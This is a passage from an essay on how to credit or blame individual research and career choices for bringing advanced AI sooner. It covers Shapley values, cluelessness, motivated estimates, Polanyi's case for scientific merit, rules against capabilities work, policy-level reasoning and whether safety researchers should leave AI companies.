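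Suppose two teams work on a discovery and together bring it forward by 12 months. Either team might have been enough alone, as with the simultaneous proofs of Parisi's conjecture. Or they might have needed each other, because one team built an instrument and the other knew how to use it.

| Who does the work | Months gained if either team is enough | Months gained if both teams are necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
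| Neither team | 0 | 0 |
| Team A only | 12 | 0 |
| Team B only | 12 | 0 |
| Both teams | 12 | 12 |

If either team alone is enough, each has an effect of zero, as Häggström noticed, and the total is zero. If both are necessary, removing either one loses all 12 months, so each has an effect of 12 months and the total is 24. Neither total matches the 12 months the world gained.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such gains in 1953. Imagine that the teams join the work one at a time, write down what each adds when it joins, and average over every possible order. With v for the months gained, Team A's *Shapley value* is

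½ × (v(A) − v(nobody)) + ½ × (v(A and B) − v(B))

If either team alone is enough, this is ½ × 12 + ½ × 0, or 6. If both are necessary, it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 12, which is also 6. Each team gets half the credit in both cases.

*Shapley values* (2019) argues for using the Shapley value instead of the counterfactual effect. The shares add up to the total, and contributors who could swap places get equal shares. Newton and Leibniz each get half of the credit for inventing calculus, although neither made a difference if the other would have invented it anyway. The method also divides blame, as in the post's example of ten people who release copies of GPT-2, where the first copy does all the damage. No single release made a difference, given the other nine, but each person gets a tenth of the blame.

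Shapley values are useful when a whole group is choosing together. Suppose twenty people can either work on a joint project that needs all of them and is worth 100, or each do a separate project worth 10. The separate projects are better because they are worth 200 in total. But if all twenty are already on the joint project, anyone who left alone would lose the group 100 and add only 10, so they all stay. Each person's Shapley value on the joint project is only 5. If everyone compares 5 with 10, they all leave, and the group does twice as much good.

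Shapley values can mislead someone deciding whether to leave a project. Suppose a project worth 100 needs all twenty of its members, so each has a Shapley value of 5, and one member could do work worth 10 elsewhere. If the other nineteen are certain to stay, leaving would destroy a project worth 100 for work worth 10. Shapley values can also favor redundant work. Suppose Team B is certain to make a discovery alone. Team A would get a Shapley share of six months by duplicating the work, and might choose this over a project that would gain the world three months, even though the duplication would add nothing. A team should use the counterfactual effect to make its own decision when everyone else's decisions are settled. The Shapley value is better for awarding prizes, assigning blame and writing rules that a whole group will follow.

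A contributor's share also depends on who counts as one contributor. In another example from *Shapley values*, a government vaccinates three million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. The charity's share of the extra vaccinations is half, or 250,000, if the government is one contributor, but only one eleventh, or about 45,000, if the government is counted as ten bodies that were all essential, even though the charity did the same thing in both cases. Anyone dividing up responsibility for ChatGPT would similarly have to decide whether OpenAI was one contributor or many.

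Shapley values do not solve the problem of the unobserved baseline either. With two teams, there are four possible combinations of who takes part, and only one of them happens. With ten teams there are 1,024, so calculating exact shares may require guessing what would have happened in the other 1,023.

### Effects nobody can foresee

Even a researcher who knew how much a paper had changed the arrival date might not know whether the change was good. The philosopher Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper "Cluelessness" distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about long-run effects. In simple cluelessness, there is no more reason to expect a good effect than a bad one, so the researcher can ignore both possibilities. For example, publishing on Tuesday instead of Wednesday changes which people meet and so, eventually, which people exist, and one of them might start a war or prevent one. In complex cluelessness,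 there are reasons to expect an effect in each direction and no good way to weigh them.

The effect of hastening AI is often a case of complex cluelessness. Beckstead (2015), in *Differential Technological Development*, examined this effect for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, using a survey from a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. Spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, the other 14 points are about 0.165 percentage points a year. Beckstead assumed that safe AI would make these other risks negligible.

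If it took 20 more years of safety research to halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%, each year of research would remove 0.125 percentage points on average. That is less than 0.165, so hastening AI by a year would make extinction less likely. If it took 10 years, each year would remove 0.25 points, and hastening AI would make extinction more likely. The answer changes at about 15 years. Nobody can say with much confidence whether halving the risk would take 10 years or 20, and Beckstead concluded that the overall effect of faster AI progress was unclear.

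The assumption of an even spread is also doubtful. If a dangerous technology is due in 2060 and AI is due in 2050, hastening AI gives no extra protection against it, because AI would arrive first anyway.

Someone could choose a single number and calculate the expected value. Greaves also discusses keeping a range of probabilities where the evidence doesn't favour any one figure. If a year of safety research removes anywhere between 0.1 and 0.25 points, hastening AI by a year could do anything from lowering the risk by 0.065 points to raising it by 0.085, so we can't use expected value to decide whether hastening AI is better or worse.

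Philosophers have proposed ways to act despite this. David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen argued in 2020 that it can be rational to follow simple procedures that ignore many long-run effects. In 2025, Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton, Anthony DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé proposed "bracketing", which roughly means setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding by the rest. Bracketing is sensible for the shipping firm's theorem, since we can set aside its unknown effects in a thousand years and judge it by its clear savings. It helps less with the robustness paper, because setting aside the paper's effect on the arrival of superintelligence would remove the main reason for worrying about the paper.

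A better reply is that AI's most important effects may not be very distant. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, people will either survive its arrival or not in the near future, even though the outcome matters for as long as humanity could have lasted. Predicting that outcome is still hard, but easier than predicting politics in the year 3000. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that most first guesses about the effects of new technologies were wrong and hoped for safety from a long series of small, correct decisions. On that view, a research group should keep revising its estimate as events unfold and prefer choices it can reverse.

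### Whose estimate is it?

When nobody can check an estimate, people find it easy to believe the one that suits them. Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, admits in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that he did this. He spent years playing down colleagues' warnings, which he describes as "believing what I needed to believe" to continue work he loved. He told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would deal with them in time.

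Researchers who do risky work can say that others would have done it anyway. This argument came up in the comments on *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), a post by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving. The post suggested that a successful and careful AI company might help prevent a catastrophe. A commenter objected that such a company would make the leading developer feel threatened and go faster. Karnofsky agreed that it would have some effect of this kind but expected it to be small, because the leader would have plenty of other competitors.

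The commenter distrusted the claim that others would have done a harmful thing anyway. The commenter thought people who make this claim are usually too certain about what would have happened otherwise and forget indirect effects, such as showing investors that a newcomer can compete. The commenter also denied that there were many competitors, arguing that in mid-2023 no other company had deployed anything as capable as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so OpenAI could have taken its time if Anthropic hadn't existed. The commenter roughly guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened the wait for transformative AI by three to five months, mainly because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had probably come out sooner.

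Karnofsky replied that releasing a product some months earlier doesn't bring transformative AI forward by as many months. The leading companies already had enough money to go at nearly full speed between ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a later ChatGPT would also have delayed government attention. He had worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022 but thought one more careful company would add much less to it once ChatGPT was out, though he remained ambivalent.

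Much of their disagreement is about this conversion. If a quarter of the commenter's figure carried over to transformative AI, three to five months would become three to five weeks, which is close to the estimates for ChatGPT in the dispute over RLHF. But neither of them had a measurement of that fraction. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He later joined Anthropic. These interests don't make him wrong, and the commenter, who wanted public campaigns to slow the companies down, also had a reason to favor one answer.

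Zarkesh describes how a whole company can acquire this bias. Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier largely by its distrust of the companies that would otherwise lead. If its staff thought better of OpenAI, they would find it harder to justify their own part in speeding up AI, so they have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Zarkesh recognised how strong this bias had been only after leaving and talking to hundreds of people outside the company. But people who resign have usually had doubts already, so Zarkesh's change of mind is weak evidence about what the rest of the staff would conclude.

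A researcher who says that others would have done the work can at least name them, write down when they would have finished, and use that date for both the benefits and the harms. Researchers can also be sincerely mistaken about this, as the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey were.

### Scientific merit

Scientists could avoid all these estimates by judging research on its scientific merit. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended this approach against the physicist J. D. Bernal and others who wanted the state to plan research for society's benefit. In "The Republic of Science" (1962), he compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. They work fastest if they can all see the puzzle and each looks for the next piece that fits. A central planner would slow them down, because nobody can know in advance which pieces will fit where. Polanyi thought scientists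 should judge a contribution by its plausibility, originality and scientific value.

Polanyi argued that nobody should choose research by its expected uses, and his best evidence was his own mistake. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on the radio about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. The atomic bomb, a use both men had missed, exploded a few months later.

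The example is weaker than it looks, because the bomb was a secret and the people building it could have answered the question at once. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep the idea from spreading. Nielsen points out that when Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt, they could explain which materials would undergo fission and how this would lead to an explosion. Admiral William Leahy, an expert on ordinary explosives, still insisted that the bomb would never go off. So the few people closest to the work can sometimes foresee its uses even when most experts can't.

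Merit also doesn't measure danger. Nielsen mentions researchers who accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, and later work that made it deadly even to vaccinated mice. Such results could be plausible, original and valuable to virologists, yet everybody might still prefer that they come later or never.

Polanyi meant merit to replace judgements about social effects. His argument is convincing for research whose uses are too distant to predict, which probably includes most pure mathematics and much basic science, but not for research a step or two away from a dangerous technology. A funder could therefore choose most projects by merit and estimate effects on timing only for the few whose danger someone can describe in detail.

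### Rules about one's own work

Another way to avoid estimating the baseline is to refuse certain kinds of work regardless of what others do. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* advises people to work on alignment at Anthropic if they must, but not to do anything there that advances capabilities. A commenter on the shortform strongly believes that people at Anthropic care about humanity's survival, but isn't sure whether their capabilities work makes survival more likely. Someone who follows Samin's rule doesn't need to settle either question.

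The main attraction of a rule against advancing capabilities is that people can't easily argue themselves out of it. Suppose a group considers 100 projects that would advance capabilities. Thirty would each do 1 unit of good, and seventy would each do 1 unit of harm. If the group judges each project correctly 80% of the time, it carries out 24 good projects and 14 harmful ones, for a net gain of 10. Following the rule would forgo this gain. But if the group badly wants to do the work, it might approve 95% of the good projects and half of the harmful ones. It would then do 28.5 units of good and 35 of harm, a net loss of 6.5, and would have done better to follow the rule.

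It is hard to decide what counts as advancing capabilities. A strict rule would forbid the robustness paper and most other practical alignment work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too fastidious about this in the past, though he sees arguments on both sides. A looser rule would forbid only work whose main purpose is to increase capabilities. It would have forbidden unlocking technology A a year early, a move that won the game when there was another route to unsafe AI. Such a rule only removes some options, so researchers still need the counterfactual standard to choose among the rest.

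People may also refuse to take part in something wrong, even if refusing changes nothing. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a keener man will take the job and work faster. George should accept if only the effects on the weapons matter. Williams thought this reasoning ignored the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do.

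Jonathan Glover made the opposing case in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each plainly leaves somebody hungry. The villagers end up just as hungry if each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, but then no bandit makes a difference that any villager would notice. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts, and that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total.

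His principle supports the counterfactual standard. A paper that brings superintelligence forward by four days isn't harmless just because nobody would notice the difference, since about ninety such papers would bring it forward by a year. But the principle doesn't help when another bandit would have taken the same bean. For that case Glover considered a principle he named after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who had written that the lie might come into the world, "but not through me". Glover preferred to judge acts by their effects, because refusing to take part does nothing for the victims if exactly the same harm happens anyway.

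George's refusal makes sense because he already thinks the weapons are wrong. Few people think it is wrong to write a robustness paper, but some may think it is wrong to build superintelligence. Carlsmith believes that no private company should be able to impose a serious risk of extinction on everyone alive. An engineer who agrees could refuse to help without claiming that the refusal would delay anything.

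### Judging policies instead of single acts

Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to ask what the whole field should do, rather than what difference one paper would make. The same question applies to careers. Suppose ten engineers are thinking about leaving an AI company. If one leaves, the other nine cover most of the work and transformative AI arrives a day later. If all ten leave, it arrives 60 days later. An engineer deciding alone would count a delay of one day, while one choosing a policy for all ten would count 60 days, or six per engineer.

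This is the best answer to the claim that somebody else would do it, when that other person is making the same claim. Its strength depends on how many people are deciding in the same way. If only three of the ten would leave for this reason, and their departure would delay AI by four days, the policy gains little more per person than one person leaving alone.

Carlsmith uses a similar argument to explain why Anthropic needn't shut down by itself. Some companies have said they will go ahead whatever the others do, so Anthropic isn't choosing for them too. This is his answer to anyone who compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all of them slowed down, and concludes that Anthropic should act as it wants every company to act. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky likewise thinks so many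 people in AI want to race that little would change if those who worry about safety withdrew.

Zarkesh is more hopeful, having seen Anthropic's competitors come to share many of its concerns. If Zarkesh is right, more companies belong in the group whose policy matters. The dispute is therefore about what other people believe and how they would respond, which is the same question the reactive baseline raises. Judging policies keeps the counterfactual standard but changes the baseline, which now removes everyone who would have made the same choice instead of just one person. It also doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse.

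### Leaving or staying

Bengio asked for a policy of this kind in October 2026, when he told researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects each company's claim that it must win the race because only it can be trusted. He thinks there is better work to do elsewhere, including at LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, but he says it needs people.

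Bengio is therefore recruiting as well as giving advice. He grants that staff have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than anyone outside.

Carlsmith makes the fullest case for joining an AI company. He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any company to build superintelligence with what we know now. He joined Anthropic anyway, to help design Claude's character. He argues that an AI company can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of frightening behaviour, set an example for other companies and support regulation. He thinks the world is probably better with Anthropic than without it, but adds that making this comparison means imagining what all its staff would otherwise be doing.

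He is also wary of relying on Anthropic to do such things when they would cost it a lot of money. Its record since then is mixed. Zarkesh notes that the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, but also moved many capabilities researchers to safety work and let outside evaluators in.

Carlsmith points out that whether Anthropic is good for the world doesn't settle what one employee should do. Suppose a safety researcher does work worth 5 units a year inside a company and could do work worth 3 outside it. If nobody else would fill the job, the researcher should stay. If the company would hire someone 80% as good, it loses only 1 unit when the researcher leaves to do work worth 3, so the researcher should go, unless the replacement would give up something valuable to take the job. People usually mention replaceability to excuse capabilities work, but it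 weakens the case for staying in a safety job in the same way.

Staff who disagree with a company can stay, or they can leave and still try to influence it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described colleagues who had accepted the race and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that some important staff who stayed have publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety, and is moving to METR, which evaluates their systems from outside.

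Most of Bengio's reasons for his advice are about effects, so the advice still faces the problem of the baseline, even though it sounds like a rule. It is most convincing for people whose work mainly speeds up AI and who could do useful safety work elsewhere, and least convincing for someone whose job gives access that no outsider has and whom the company would replace with someone less willing to object.

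### A presumption in favour of progress

Coefficient Giving's early view was that economic and technological progress is good by default. Beckstead explained that the organisation thought it had very limited ability to predict the effects of research. It still considered some investigation worthwhile, in case there were reasons strong enough to change its priorities.

History strongly supports the presumption in favor of progress, since most people live much better than their ancestors did. Ord replies that past improvements can't show whether progress is also bringing humanity's end closer. This is a good reason not to treat the presumption as proof, but the presumption can still be a reasonable starting point for people whose estimates are bad.

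A simple calculation shows how much it should count for. Suppose the average research project is worth +1, and the values of individual projects typically differ from this by P. A group estimates that its own project is worth −2, with a typical error of E. If both follow a normal distribution, its best overall judgement is

w × (−2) + (1 − w) × 1, where w = P² / (P² + E²)

If P is 1 and E is 3, w is 0.1 and the project is worth about +0.7, so the group should go ahead despite its own estimate. If E is only 0.5, w is 0.8 and the project is worth −1.4. The presumption outweighs the estimate whenever E is above about 1.4. The presumption therefore limits the counterfactual standard most where estimates are least reliable, and hardly at all where somebody can describe the harm precisely, as with a method for breaking encryption that people still use.

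The calculation doesn't show which projects belong in the average. Nielsen thinks people have coped surprisingly well with the problems that technology has created so far. If superintelligence were not on the horizon, Nielsen would probably leave those worries to later generations. Someone can consistently presume that battery research is good without presuming the same about research that brings superintelligence closer, because nobody has experience of how that usually turns out.
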